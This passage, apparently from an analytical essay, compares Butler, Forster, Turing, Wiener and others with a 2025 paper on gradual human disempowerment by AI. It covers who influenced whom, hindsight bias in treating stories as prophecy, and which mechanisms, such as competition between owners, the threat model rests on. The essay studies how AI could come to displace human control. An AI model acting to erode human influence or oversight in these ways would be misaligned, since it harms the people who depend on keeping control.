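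Worship, tolerance of decline, and contentment mattered a great deal to the older writers but have little place in the 2025 paper. When Vashti talks to her son on a screen, she thinks he looks sad but can't be sure, because the Machine doesn't transmit fine shades of expression. Forster says that people had long ago accepted something "good enough", in conversation as in artificial fruit. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect people to adopt AI companions that are worse company than a human being, because the companions have endless patience, and AI pictures that are worse than the best human ones, because they are cheap. But they treat this as a reason why AI will spread, while Forster goes on to show people who have forgotten anything better putting up with stinking bath water.

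Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and social norms in favour of human influence. Each of these remedies depends on people who mind losing their influence. Jedlička expects people to resist AI, but people who revered a machine, or were merely comfortable with it, might resist the remedies instead. Christiano is closer to Forster on this point, since he expects people to be getting richer and to have real disagreements about whether anything has gone wrong.

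### Who read whom

Saying that Forster anticipated the 2025 paper could mean that the paper's idea came from him, or only that he had a similar idea first. There is good evidence that older writers took ideas from one another, but none in the paper that it drew directly on them.

Forster's debt to Butler is the clearest. The Reading Experience Database records that he read a borrowed copy of *Erewhon* in Germany, where he worked as a tutor in 1905, four years before his story appeared. He also went to the Erewhon Dinners, which Butler's friend Henry Festing Jones held every year from 1908 to 1914 in Butler's memory (St John's College, Cambridge, *Letters from E.M. Forster to Henry Festing Jones (1909-13)*). Much later, in a radio broadcast, Forster named Butler, Jane Austen and Proust among the writers who had most influenced him. *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (Glenn, 2019) identifies the Wells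 utopia that Forster was answering as *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899).

Turing and Wiener both mention Butler, so they knew of his warning, but they may have reached their own independently. Turing uses *Erewhon* to illustrate a conclusion he had reached by thinking about machines that learn. Wiener defends Butler with evidence Butler did not have, from a checkers program. The name of the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's *Dune* alludes to Butler, as Sci Phi Journal points out.

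The 2025 paper's reference list has about 70 entries, none by these early writers. The clearest influence on the paper is Christiano. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes the paper as an expansion of his prediction, and Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, had replied to Christiano's post in 2019. Kulveit was more hopeful then, suggesting that what people value might be a combination of things they can measure, and that seeking influence might take so much computing that training would partly suppress it.

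A reference list can't rule out indirect influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh, who cites Butler, Turing and Wiener. They also cite *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which quotes Turing's remark about *Erewhon*. Christiano says that none of his concerns are new, but doesn't say where he found them. People also seldom cite the science fiction they read as teenagers.

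### Hindsight, and the stories nobody quotes

Even if the older writers had the idea first, they may have been lucky rather than perceptive. Writers have imagined many futures with machines, including some that nobody quotes as prophecies. Taylor and Dorin describe three of these. In a story from 1933, robots from another planet have lived in caverns under the Earth for tens of thousands of years. In one from 1939, robots have outlived the human race and are trying to build successors before they rust. In another, from 1943, explorers defeat an intelligence the size of a galaxy with a machine that makes torpedoes and copies of itself.

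Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works. If each had only a one in thirty chance of resembling a particular worry of 2025, about ten would resemble it by luck, and people would now reprint those ten. Forster's "The Machine Stops" shows how a story's reputation depends on later events. According to Engelsberg Ideas, readers mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century and began to praise its predictions once they could talk through screens. They might have rediscovered a different story if another technology had spread instead.

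Readers looking for predictions also tend to remember the details of a story that match the present and overlook the others. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti silences her callers for three minutes, and when she switches them back on, the room fills with bells and questions about everything she has missed. This will be familiar to anyone with a phone. But in the same few pages, parents' duties end when a child is born, the Machine assigns the child a room on the other side of the world, and earlier generations have destroyed the forests of the Himalayas to make newspapers.

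The clearest failure is the prediction that people's bodies would degenerate, even though three of the best-known authors agreed on it. It appears in *Erewhon*, in Eliot's chapter and in Forster's story, where Vashti is about five feet tall and has no teeth or hair. So far the opposite has happened in many ways. People in England are taller and live roughly twice as long as they did when *Erewhon* came out. They are also heavier and many take less exercise, so the writers weren't completely wrong, and a change over many generations could still come.

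It can be hard to tell when a prediction has failed. S. Fowler Wright, Campbell and Philip K. Dick all wrote about machines that design better machines. In 2018, Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific research on such machines. By 2026, Claude was writing most of the code at the company that makes it, so their stories now look more accurate. Butler gave no dates, so events could confirm his prediction but could hardly refute it.

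A researcher could test the old writers more fairly by choosing the stories before reading them, perhaps taking every story a magazine printed in a given year. The researcher would then list each story's predictions and ask people who had never heard of gradual disempowerment to score them. Even a good score would have limited meaning, because the 2025 argument is itself a forecast. A match between Butler and Kulveit shows that they had the same worry 150 years apart, but both could be wrong.

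### Why the resemblance may still matter

The resemblance is worth taking seriously mainly because the writers were looking at such different machines. Butler was looking at steam engines, Forster at the telephone exchange, Vonnegut at a milling machine, Wiener at a program that played checkers, and Kulveit and colleagues at language models. Since the warning has outlasted steam power and returned with each new technology, it may depend on things that change very little, such as competition between owners and people's liking for convenience.

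Several of these writers knew the earlier warnings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. But the later writers also added evidence of their own. Vonnegut, for example, had seen a milling machine replace skilled work.

One early case does look independent. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of modern economics, described a thinking machine to a debating society in Cambridge. Taylor and Dorin explain that its brain was a set of wheels connected by bands, which tightened whenever two wheels moved at the same time, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. It could also learn from good and bad results, and it might make copies of itself with small differences, which natural selection would act on. Marshall had probably not seen Butler's letter in a Christchurch newspaper, and his own paper stayed unpublished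 until 1994, so none of the later writers could have borrowed from it.

Two people thus seem to have thought of evolving machines separately, within about four years of each other. This supports the view that the idea was easy to reach once Darwin had published. But Marshall wanted to explain how minds work and gave no warning, so his example doesn't support the view that anyone who thinks clearly about such machines will be afraid of them.

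The warning's long history can count against it, because people have been saying since 1863 that machines will take control, and people still run governments and companies. This objection is fair against Wiener, who put dates on his forecast of unemployment and got them wrong. It is weaker against Butler and Turing, who were writing about machines that nobody had yet built. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI is the first technology that could replace people's thinking in general. If they are right, a century and a half of experience with looms and calculators is weak evidence about what AI will do, though every generation has had some reason to think its own machines were different.

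Evidence from outside the stories is therefore a better test of each mechanism than the number of writers who believed in it. Many writers warned of bodily degeneration, but there is very little evidence for it. There is much more evidence for competition. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on rivalry between states, which concludes that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Butler made the same point about machinery, but the researchers reached it by studying governments. The argument from need has no real precedent in the old warnings, but the history of taxes, armies and oil supports it better than a short story could.
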